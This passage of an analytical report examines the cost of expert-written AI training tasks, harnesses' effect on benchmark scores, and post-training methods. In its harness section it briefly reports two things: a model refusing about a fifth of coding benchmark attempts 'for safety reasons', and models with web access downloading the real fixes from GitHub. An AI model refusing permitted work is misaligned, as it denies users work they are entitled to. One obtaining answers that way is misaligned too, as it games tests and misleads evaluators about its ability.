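Whether a lab should buy expert tasks depends on their price and how much a model learns from them. Most of the price goes to the annotators, whose pay varies widely.

### Advertised pay

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertisements on the platforms that hire annotators. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. This table compares the median rates that different platforms advertised over the previous four weeks:

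| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

The gaps are partly due to platforms hiring in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the pay of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The categories are also broad, so one platform's medical roles may be for surgeons and another's for nursing students.

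Rare specialists can earn much more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a condensed matter physicist, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most annotators earn far less. The same article reports that experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform. ForkLog's *Office AI* reports that Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, said in 2025 that about 20% of its contractors earned more than $90 an hour.

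Mercor's finances allow a rough estimate of its annotators' average pay. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the company's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of that report by 茄子 (2026), adds that Mercor had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue by June and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

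Mercor's revenue was growing, so it probably took in at least $307 million in the second quarter, or half of the six-month total, and at most $500 million, or three months at June's rate. Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours that quarter. Customers therefore paid roughly $120 to $200 an hour on average, of which the experts earned roughly $80 to $130.

### The companies in between

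According to Kourabi and Patel, most of these companies began by using AI to interview job applicants or by matching people to jobs, then found that supplying experts to AI labs was a better business. A founder told Barber and Denain that the companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it.

Scale AI used to be one of the largest suppliers. After Meta invested $14 billion in it, several other labs mostly stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to know what data they wanted. Surge and Mercor took over much of the work. Handshake AI recruits students and graduates as well as established professionals. Turing has built more than 1,000 practice environments, including copies of Airbnb and Zendesk.

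These companies are privately owned, and estimates of their revenue differ. Bloomberg reported that Scale's 2024 revenue was about $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion. Dataconomy puts Surge's revenue for that year at $1.2 billion, but Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that it was closer to $1 billion a year. Mercor has grown fastest. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than for all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the half-year revenue came from companies that build AI models.

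*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. But Mercor is also preparing to rely less on AI labs, which it expects to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It expects the rest to come from startups and large companies that want to adapt models for their own use.

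Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants them to compete, which should bring prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more in total, and it is building its own team to avoid paying the suppliers' margins. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that hired the same experts itself could save up to 33% of what Mercor charges, minus the cost of recruiting and managing them.

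### Insecure projects and unpaid time

The high rates attract a wide range of people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings. Even the best-qualified can be out of work when a project ends.

The way labs buy data probably contributes to this. At some labs, individual researchers make their own deals with data companies, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*. A researcher testing an idea may need only 500 examples. The data company then has little reason to keep paying the people who wrote them, since it can recruit a new group for the next order.

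Unpaid preparation also lowers annotators' effective hourly pay more when projects are short. Suppose a lawyer spends six unpaid hours on an interview, a screening test and the project's instructions, then works for $140 an hour. If the project ends after 20 hours, she has earned about $108 an hour. If it lasts 200 hours, she has earned about $136. Annotators therefore can't reliably estimate their income from an advertised rate unless they also know how long the work will last. Software engineers whom Foody recruited for Scale, before Mercor became Scale's competitor, also complained of missed pay, according to *Feeding the machine*.

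### Paying by the item

Piecework pays annotators only for accepted items, so the buyer doesn't pay for slow or unsuccessful work. But it can also reward hurrying. Suppose a platform pays $100 per accepted task. A careful annotator takes three hours over each task and reviewers accept 90% of them, so she earns $30 an hour. Another takes one hour and reviewers accept half of his, so he earns $50 an hour. The careful annotator would earn more per hour only if reviewers accepted fewer than 30% of the faster annotator's tasks.

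The annotator's rushing also costs the buyer money. Reviewers have to read two of his submissions for every one they accept, and they will miss some of his mistakes. If they check a task's format more reliably than its content, piecework encourages annotators to focus on the format.

Paying only for questions that a model gets wrong also rewards annotators for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, which are much quicker to write than difficult questions. The platform then needs a reviewer who knows the subject well enough to catch them, and paying that reviewer offsets some of the saving.

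Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives people a reason to work slowly. Platforms respond with monitoring software and target times. If the target times are too short, annotators cut corners anyway, like the retail expert in Dzieza's article who started using chatbots.

### What a task costs

Most practice tasks for reinforcement learning cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. A few very complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. At $120 to $200 an hour, including the supplier's share, $1,000 would pay for about five to eight hours of an expert's work.

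When a task takes place in a copy of a website or an office program, its cost includes a share of the cost of that copy. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copy of a simple website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT Agent. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. If a lab uses the Slack copy for 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100. These costs fall if the lab reuses the copies for later models.

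Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as deals that let the supplier sell the same product to other labs. At that rate, a set of tasks that costs $200,000 without exclusivity might cost $800,000 to $1 million with it. The extra money buys an advantage over competitors but doesn't improve the tasks, so rising spending on data may partly reflect more exclusive deals rather than more or better work.

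Training a model on a task often costs more than buying the task. Mechanize's founders estimate the training cost at about $2,400 per task, in total, over five training runs. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on all of them would cost another $2.4 billion.

### The cost of a usable task

A generated task can be extremely cheap to make, but a lab may have to discard most of what it generates. The cost of each task that it keeps is

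$$\text{cost per usable item} = \frac{\text{making} + \text{checking}}{\text{share accepted}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that expert-written tasks cost $1,000 each to make and check, and the lab accepts 80% of them. Each accepted task then costs $1,000/0.8, or $1,250. If generated tasks cost $25 each to make and check, but the lab accepts only 10% of them, each accepted task costs $25/0.1, or $250, which is still a fifth as much.

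This comparison assumes that every accepted task is sound. If the lab trains on a faulty one, it also wastes computing time. The cost of each sound task is then

$$C = \frac{(m+c)/a + f\,w}{1-f}$$

where m is the cost of making a task, c the cost of checking it, a the share of tasks accepted, f the share of accepted tasks that are faulty, and w the computing cost wasted on each faulty task. The lab has to pay for the faulty tasks as well as the sound ones, which is why the formula divides by 1 − f.

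Suppose 5% of the accepted human tasks and 20% of the accepted generated ones are faulty, and each wastes $2,400:

| | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Making and checking one task | $1,000 | $25 |
| Share accepted | 80% | 10% |
| Cost per accepted task | $1,250 | $250 |
| Share of accepted tasks that are faulty | 5% | 20% |
| Wasted computing per accepted task | $120 | $480 |
| Cost per sound task | $1,442 | $913 |

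Generated tasks are still cheaper, but by much less. If 31% of accepted generated tasks were faulty, the two kinds would cost about the same. At the 64% defect rate that Yao and colleagues found in one public collection, a sound generated task would cost about $5,000, although a lab that knew about so many faults would filter the collection first. If a lab used each task in only one training run, a faulty task would waste $480, and generated tasks would remain cheaper until about 60% of them were faulty.

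Better checking can therefore be a good investment, especially if a model filters the tasks before an engineer checks them. The engineers who cleaned up SWE-bench Pro spent about 50 minutes on each faulty task, which comes to about $92 at $110 an hour. If an engineer spent that long on every generated task, the cost per accepted task would rise from $250 to $1,170, almost as much as a human task. If a model first discarded the bad 90% and the engineer checked only the rest, the cost would be about $342.

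But a sound human task may also improve a model more than a sound generated one. The human task costs 58% more in the table, but training on either kind costs another $2,400, so the totals are $3,842 and $3,313. The human task therefore has to improve the model only 16% more to be worth its higher price. Mechanize's founders argue for expensive tasks on the same grounds.

The formula leaves out some effects that are hard to express in dollars. A faulty task can make the model worse as well as waste money. Quality control may also limit how many good tasks a lab can get, however much it pays.

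Suppliers also combine the two methods. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on salaries. If "salaries" covers only the company's own staff, the comparison leaves out payments to its experts. Either way, a lab that buys data from Mercor is paying for machine work as well as human work.

### Does labelling cost more than compute?

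Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They added up the revenues of data companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the computing cost of training leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

The two totals cover very different things. For the data companies, Zhu and Kang counted all revenue, including revenue from work for other customers and for models that were never released. Scale, for example, also labelled data for self-driving cars and online shops. For compute, they counted only the final training run of each selected model, as their footnotes state. This leaves out the experiments and failed runs that a lab needs before it can train the final model.

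Suppose a lab spends $400 million on computing for experiments, $100 million on computing for the final training run and $150 million on labelling. Labelling then costs 1.5 times as much as the final run but 30% as much as all the computing. The first comparison is useful to someone who already has a finished training method and wants to train one more model, but it doesn't show how a lab divides its research budget.

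OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. That includes salaries and data as well as computing, but it is three to four times the combined revenue of Scale and Surge, and OpenAI was only one of their potential customers.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the labelling growth to Mercor. Mercor did grow enormously, but it started from almost nothing, and the 88-fold figure is very hard to believe as a growth rate for the whole industry. Scale and Surge together earned at least $2 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 88 would leave less than $25 million for both in 2023.

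They give two further examples, assuming a price of $100 per training item. MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent about $500,000 on computing for reinforcement learning of its M1 model, using about 140,000 items. Having people label all of them would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost only $360 to train, but having people label its 600 items would have cost about $60,000.

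These calculations estimate what the data would cost if people made it, not what either developer paid. They are a good argument that a small team can't afford to replace synthetic data with expert work. But the cost of a single run is again a poor measure of a company's spending on compute. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, more than 280 times the cost of the M1 run.

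### What the labs spend

Company accounts allow a fairer comparison, although they rarely show data spending separately. Epoch AI compiled these figures for three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Running models for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | Included below | 48 | 72 |
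| Everything else | 2,900 | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Spending on paid data must fall into the last category, unless a company's own employees make the data. For Anthropic, the upper limit is therefore $2.9 billion, or about 70% of its spending on research computing. The true figure must be far lower, because the $2.9 billion also covers salaries, marketing and offices.

The two Chinese companies list staff costs separately, which allows tighter limits on what they spent on outside data. MiniMax spent at most $86 million, equal to 61% of its spending on research computing, and Z.ai spent at most $48 million, or 26%. Both limits still include marketing and other expenses. These companies may buy less human data than American labs, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

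Epoch based its Anthropic figures on projections from December 2025, and the company's later IPO filings show higher costs. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the operating loss at more than $8 billion. Together these imply total costs of more than $12.6 billion, at least $2.9 billion above Epoch's estimate.

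Epoch started from a measure of losses that leaves out depreciation and often the cost of shares given to employees, which may explain much of the gap. If none of the extra cost was computing, the most Anthropic could have spent on data doubles to about $5.8 billion. That is more than the $4.1 billion for research computing, so Anthropic's accounts alone no longer prove that it spent less on data than on compute. It still very likely did, because the $5.8 billion also has to cover all its salaries.

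In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026 and conclude that spending on compute will still far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

Anthropic's computing costs support this conclusion. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If it spent $500 million on environments in the same six months, half the amount it had discussed, that would be equal to about 6% of its compute and infrastructure spending. Some of the computing served customers, so the percentage would be higher if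 compared with research computing alone.

In the same period, all the model companies together paid Mercor about $560 million, which is also about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure. Even if labs paid all suppliers combined five times that amount, the total would be less than a third of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*. ForkLog repeats these figures. OpenAI's actual spending may have been quite different.

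Zitron's article puts OpenAI's actual research and development costs for 2025 at $19.18 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that the Financial Times confirmed a figure above $19 billion. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably for training models. The planned $1 billion for data would equal about 5% of the research and development costs and 9% of the payments to Microsoft. If OpenAI counts data as research, its data spending has to fit within the $8.6 billion left after the Microsoft payments, which also has to cover researchers' pay.

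OpenAI's computing costs are also rising faster than its planned data spending, which would have to grow about 50% a year to go from $1 billion to $8 billion in five years. The company spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Projected spending on training and running models through 2030 is $665 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If data spending grew steadily to $8 billion, it would total about $21 billion from 2026 to 2030, or roughly 3% of that amount.

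OpenAI's forecasts for data spending have been inconsistent, however. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast of $500 million in one year for acquiring training data, with lower spending later. The $500 million may be mainly for licences to existing text, which would explain why this spending falls while spending on experts rises.

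## What the software around the model contributes

A company can raise a finished model's scores by improving the harness, the software around the model, without buying any data. If better harnesses explain much of the recent progress, less of it can be due to human-made or synthetic data.

### One bug fix, with and without a harness

Suppose an online shop charges for delivery twice whenever a customer edits an order. A programmer pastes a complaint about this into a bare model, which can only read text and write a reply. The model hasn't seen any of the shop's 400 code files, so it guesses, writing a plausible fix to a function called "update_order" that doesn't exist in the shop's code.

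In a harness, the same model works in a loop. The harness sends it the complaint, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the code for "delivery fee". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The model opens two files and finds that one adds the fee when a customer places an order and the other adds it again at every edit. Its first correction fails because it misquoted the line it wanted to replace, so the harness returns the error message and the model tries again. The model then runs the shop's tests, which fail because new orders now have no delivery fee. After one more correction the tests pass, and the model stops.

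| Part of the harness | What it does | Failure it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describe the setting and the rules | Finishing without running the tests |
| Tools and file access | Let the model search, read, edit and run code | Guessing at code it hasn't seen |
| Context management | Shortens or summarises old results | Running out of room in a long conversation |
| Memory | Saves notes for later sessions | Working out the same project again every day |
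| Retries | Return errors and continue interrupted replies | Losing the whole attempt to one slip |
| Checks | Run tests on the result | Handing in a fix that doesn't work |
| Helper agents | Read parts of the code and report back | Filling the main conversation with irrelevant files |

Context management can matter a great deal when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and changed how the harness handled long conversations. The model fully solved 43 of 169 programming tasks with the ordinary conversation history, and 72 when the harness shortened old results and intervened whenever the model stalled or repeated itself. Most users have far larger context windows, so they would probably gain less.

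A retry can be as simple as prompting the model to continue when its reply exceeds the length limit. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in several harnesses on 445 programming tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Exceeding the limit ended 34 attempts in OpenCode, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode's overall solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower, probably in large part for this reason.

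A harness helps much less when the model misunderstands the job. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional work from 55 fields and classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three quarters of these failures, the model had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach, often because it lacked specialised knowledge. Expert training data might well help there.

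### The same model in different harnesses

The makers of the command-line test in *Terminal-Bench* (2026) have since repaired its 28 faulty tasks and released it as version 2.1. These results from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compare Terminus 2, a plain harness from the makers of the test, with the harness that each model's own developer sells:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's harness | Difference |
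|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.9% | 66.1% | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8% | 77.3% | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 83.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% | +2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 83.8% | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% | −8.1 |

The two older GPT models depended heavily on the harness, while the strongest models did almost as well in the plain harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found a similar pattern, in which models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness. For nine of the ten, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose, where it had trouble choosing the right tools.

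Other tests show gaps of about the same size. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses on office work and found a median gap of 8.6 points between a model's best and worst harness. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026) reports gaps of 20 points or more for Claude Opus 4.6 on a Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

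Some of these gaps may come more from settings than from software. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 mini 54.7% in Terminus 2, almost 18 points more than Snorkel AI's table gives for the same model and harness. It also gives GPT-5.5 76.4% in Terminus 2 but only 57.3% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, which reverses the order in the table above. Vals AI's attempts in Codex took about half as long as those in Terminus 2, so the model may have been reasoning less. Even a good harness will also score badly if it isn't properly connected to the test. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

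Most comparisons also run each combination of model and harness only once, so their results may partly reflect chance. Liu and Han measured how often results flipped between pass and fail on the 45 hardest repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Rerunning the same harness flipped a median of 13% of tasks, and switching harnesses also flipped 13%. Averaged over seven models, no harness did reliably better than another.

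They did find real differences for particular pairs of model and harness. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each of two runs. That put it 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, an academic harness whose only tool is a command line. The best harness therefore depends on the model, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of models.

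Harnesses often differ more in cost than in results. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could easily be chance, but each solved task cost three times as much in Claude Code. GitHub reports that its Copilot harness completes about as many tasks as the model developers' own harnesses, usually with fewer tokens. A harness that uses more tokens can also do worse. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

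### Different models in the same harness

Changing the model usually makes a larger difference than changing the harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 14 models in the same harness solved between 4.3% and 21.1% of the tasks, a range of 16.8 points. The range was 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5, and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, found that the spread among models was 5.2 times the spread among harnesses. In Liu and Han's experiment, changing the model altered the outcome of 26% of the hardest tasks, twice as many as changing the harness did.

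These ratios depend on what the researchers included. Vals AI ran about 70 models in Terminus 2, and their scores range from 10.9% to 87.6%, largely because some of the models are small and cheap. In *Harness-Bench*, the ten models were 11 to 15 points apart in each of the five best harnesses, not much more than the 5 to 9.5 points by which the choice of harness usually changed the score.

Comparing models over time is more useful for explaining progress. In Vals AI's results, which all use the same harness, Anthropic's Opus models rose from 68.5% (Opus 4.7, released in April 2026) to 87.6% (Opus 5.5, released in September). The newer model also used about a fifth as many tokens per task (270,000 instead of 1.27 million). Neither a better harness nor a larger token budget can explain that gain, so it must have come mostly from the model itself.

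Improving the harness while keeping the same model seems to have done little to raise scores on these tests in the same period. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one model in 35 consecutive releases of a harness. Liu and Han report that the later releases brought no significant gain in scores but nearly doubled token use. They also found that Claude Opus 5 solved the same number of the 45 hardest repair tasks, give or take one, in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current release.

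These results mostly concern programming tasks that one agent can finish alone. Harnesses may have contributed more to very large projects, where many helper agents divide the work. Even an old harness is far better than none, because a bare model couldn't fix the shop's delivery charges at all.

### Harnesses built by other models

Models can now build harnesses for other models, which engineers used to do by hand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) had various models build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. They tested the harnesses on four sets of questions about what characters in a story or a household know, believe and want. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote and revised its harness, and submitted it for a test on 3,900 questions.

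Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini had an average accuracy of 0.49. All 57 automatic harnesses improved on this, reaching 0.76 on average and 0.91 at best. The larger GPT-5.4 reached only 0.62 without a harness. A harness that people had designed for this kind of question scored 0.94, slightly higher than the best automatic one.

Harnesses built by stronger models produced larger gains. With builders working in Codex, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 from harnesses it had built for itself and 0.31 from those built by stronger models. These averages come from only nine runs, and the two stronger builders differed widely. GPT-5.5's harnesses added about 0.41, while those of the coding model Codex-5.3 added only about 0.22. With builders working in the coding tool Cursor, the gap was smaller. GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.22 from its own harnesses and 0.27 from those of other models, partly because the other models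 included some weak builders.

It is debatable how much these harnesses helped GPT-5.4-mini reason, because many of them answered questions with ordinary code, without calling the model. For example, code can keep track of who was in the room when someone moved the ball. One harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered practically every question with code and fixed rules, and got 88% right. That score measures how well Opus worked out the pattern behind the questions, and such a harness would be useless for fixing the shop's software.

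Harnesses that answered more questions using code tended to score higher. But Qian and colleagues caution that their comparisons of individual techniques show only correlations, because the builders combined several techniques in each harness. For example, the seven harnesses that double-checked answers scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.78 for the rest. Weaker builders may have been more likely to use double-checking, so the gap doesn't show that it lowers scores.

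Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger of the two target models, gained much less from the same five builders than GPT-5.4-mini did (0.11 compared with 0.26). The harness made Gemini-3.5-flash worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set.

### When training absorbs the harness

Testing the same model in different harnesses still doesn't fully separate the effect of the harness from the effect of training. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, developers reportedly train some models, including Claude, for particular harnesses. If Claude does better in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, Claude Code may be the better software, or Claude may just have been trained more with it.

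Successful runs also become training data. Most open collections of such runs come from a single harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (2026) tested four models fine-tuned on runs like these, and each did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained in. Liu and Han put the largest loss at 29 points. The models' performance varied much less between harnesses before fine-tuning, so they had probably learned habits that suit only one harness.

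Reinforcement learning may make models less dependent on the harness they were trained in. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested trained models in a harness they hadn't used before. A model trained by reinforcement learning produced a valid submission in 83.9% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a model trained to copy example runs.

Developers can also use a harness as a temporary aid in training. *AutoScaffold* (2026) gives a small model guidance during some of its reinforcement learning, then tests it without the guidance. The amount of guidance matters. When every group of attempts at a household task received it, the trained model succeeded 86.0% of the time, slightly less often than a model trained without guidance.

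In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), Gai, Block and Risteski examined when a model can learn to do without its harness. They began with tiny models that closed nested brackets or solved a box-pushing puzzle. A harness let each model search through possible moves, backtracking when it went wrong. The researchers then trained "students" on records of these searches and tested them without the harness. Students the same size as the original models never performed as well as those models did in their harnesses, even with more records, longer training or different record formats.

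Larger students did match and eventually beat their teachers. Students of the original size could also match a teacher with a simpler harness, at least on familiar kinds of problem. On a separate arithmetic task, a model that wrote out more reasoning steps caught up with one that used a search harness.

Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the gap. If a model can identify whether a direct train runs between two towns, a harness can find out whether any route connects two distant towns by keeping a list of the towns reached so far and querying the model about trains from each one. Each query is a simple lookup, but deciding whether a route exists is much harder in general. That problem is complete for a class called NL, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. A network with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, even if it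 writes a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the size of the map. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, no such network can replace the harness on every map.

The proof doesn't cover models that write much longer chains of reasoning, as current reasoning models do. This may be one reason the strongest models depend less on their harnesses.

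The same gap appeared with a real language model. Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, solved 43.6% of a set of competition maths problems when a harness called it 85 times per problem. A student of the same size that answered in one pass levelled off at about 36%. Letting fine-tuning change more of the student added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

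When a larger student does match its teacher, it can do in one pass what the old model needed 85 calls to do. The harness contributed to this gain by producing the training data, using a model that couldn't have solved as many problems alone. It is easy to overlook that contribution and attribute the gain only to better data.

### Headline scores and the inference budget

The inference budget is the amount of computing that a model uses while working on a task. A harness with reliable checks can use a larger budget to raise the model's score. Suppose a model fixes 40% of bugs at the first attempt, each new attempt has the same chance of success, and the harness can detect whether a fix works. With up to three attempts, it would fix 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, without any improvement in the model itself.

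The budget is hard to hold constant when comparing harnesses. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an outside evaluator can't correct. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the effort, tokens and cost of each entry for a harder version of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code leads with 64.8%, using 8 billion tokens for $4,700, while GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex scores 58.2%, using 1.5 billion tokens for $600. The model, the harness and the budget all differ between these entries, so the 6.6-point gap doesn't measure the difference between the models.

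Some published scores also include the work of several agents or a second model. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compared scores from mid-2026. OpenAI's top entry, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, used a mode with several agents. Anthropic's 84.3% for Fable 5 included the 20.9% of attempts in which Fable refused the task for safety reasons and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Tools can also give a model access to the answers. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, and the researchers had to discard those runs.

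Even when all the scores are available, the share of a gain credited to the harness can depend on whether the harness or the model is changed first. In Snorkel AI's results, moving from GPT-5.4 in the Terminus 2 harness to GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness raises the score from 54.8% to 83.2%, a gain of 28.4 points. Changing the harness first adds 22.5 of those points (79%), while changing it after the model adds only 5.2 (18%). A company that announced only the 28.4-point gain would therefore give outsiders almost no evidence about its training data.

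Evaluators who want to compare only the models therefore keep the rest of the test setup the same. SWE-bench runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for one of its leaderboards, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* limits each model to 2 million tokens, not counting repeated text that the system has stored. This is much fairer than comparing headline scores, but it still disadvantages models trained for a different harness.

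## What the training method contributes when the data are held fixed

A company can also improve a model by training it differently on the same tasks. But new methods usually come with new tasks, new graders and more computing, so it is easy to credit the method with gains that came from those other changes. Li and colleagues give the example of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. DAPO changes the training formula, but it also discards tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so a developer who switches from GRPO to DAPO changes the data too.

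Li and colleagues list what a report should disclose before anyone can attribute a gain. These are some of the main items, with the mistake that each omission can cause:

| What to disclose | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Crediting the method with skills from earlier training |
| Source and filtering of the tasks | Crediting the method with the effect of better tasks |
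| Who wrote the example solutions | Overlooking help from a stronger model |
| Grader and its version | Mistaking more lenient marking for progress |
| Number of distinct tasks, how often the lab reuses them, and training compute | Mistaking a longer run for a better method |
| Harness and inference budget | Mistaking a more generous test for better training |

### Different methods on the same problems

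Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using the same software throughout. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions to these problems, while reinforcement learning used only their final answers. Two other methods, DPO and SimPO, used pairs of better and worse answers that a model had generated, and trained on them directly without a reward model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems:

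| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.0% | Not tested |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

For the smaller model, reinforcement learning did 3.6 points better than fine-tuning and didn't need the worked solutions. But it required the model to write four attempts at each problem and used two chips per run instead of one.

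SimPO came last of the four methods at the smaller size and first of the three at the larger size. Formatting probably explains much of this reversal, because the test accepts only answers in a set format. At 7 billion parameters, looser marking would raise the fine-tuned model's score by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9, leaving them at about 80% and 81%. The choice of method also made almost no difference on MATH, a harder test that wasn't part of the training, where the smaller models' scores were all within 0.54 points of one another.

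In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with six reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO and DAPO, on the same 2,000 maths problems. The models' first-attempt accuracy on similar held-out problems differed by at most 1.3 points.

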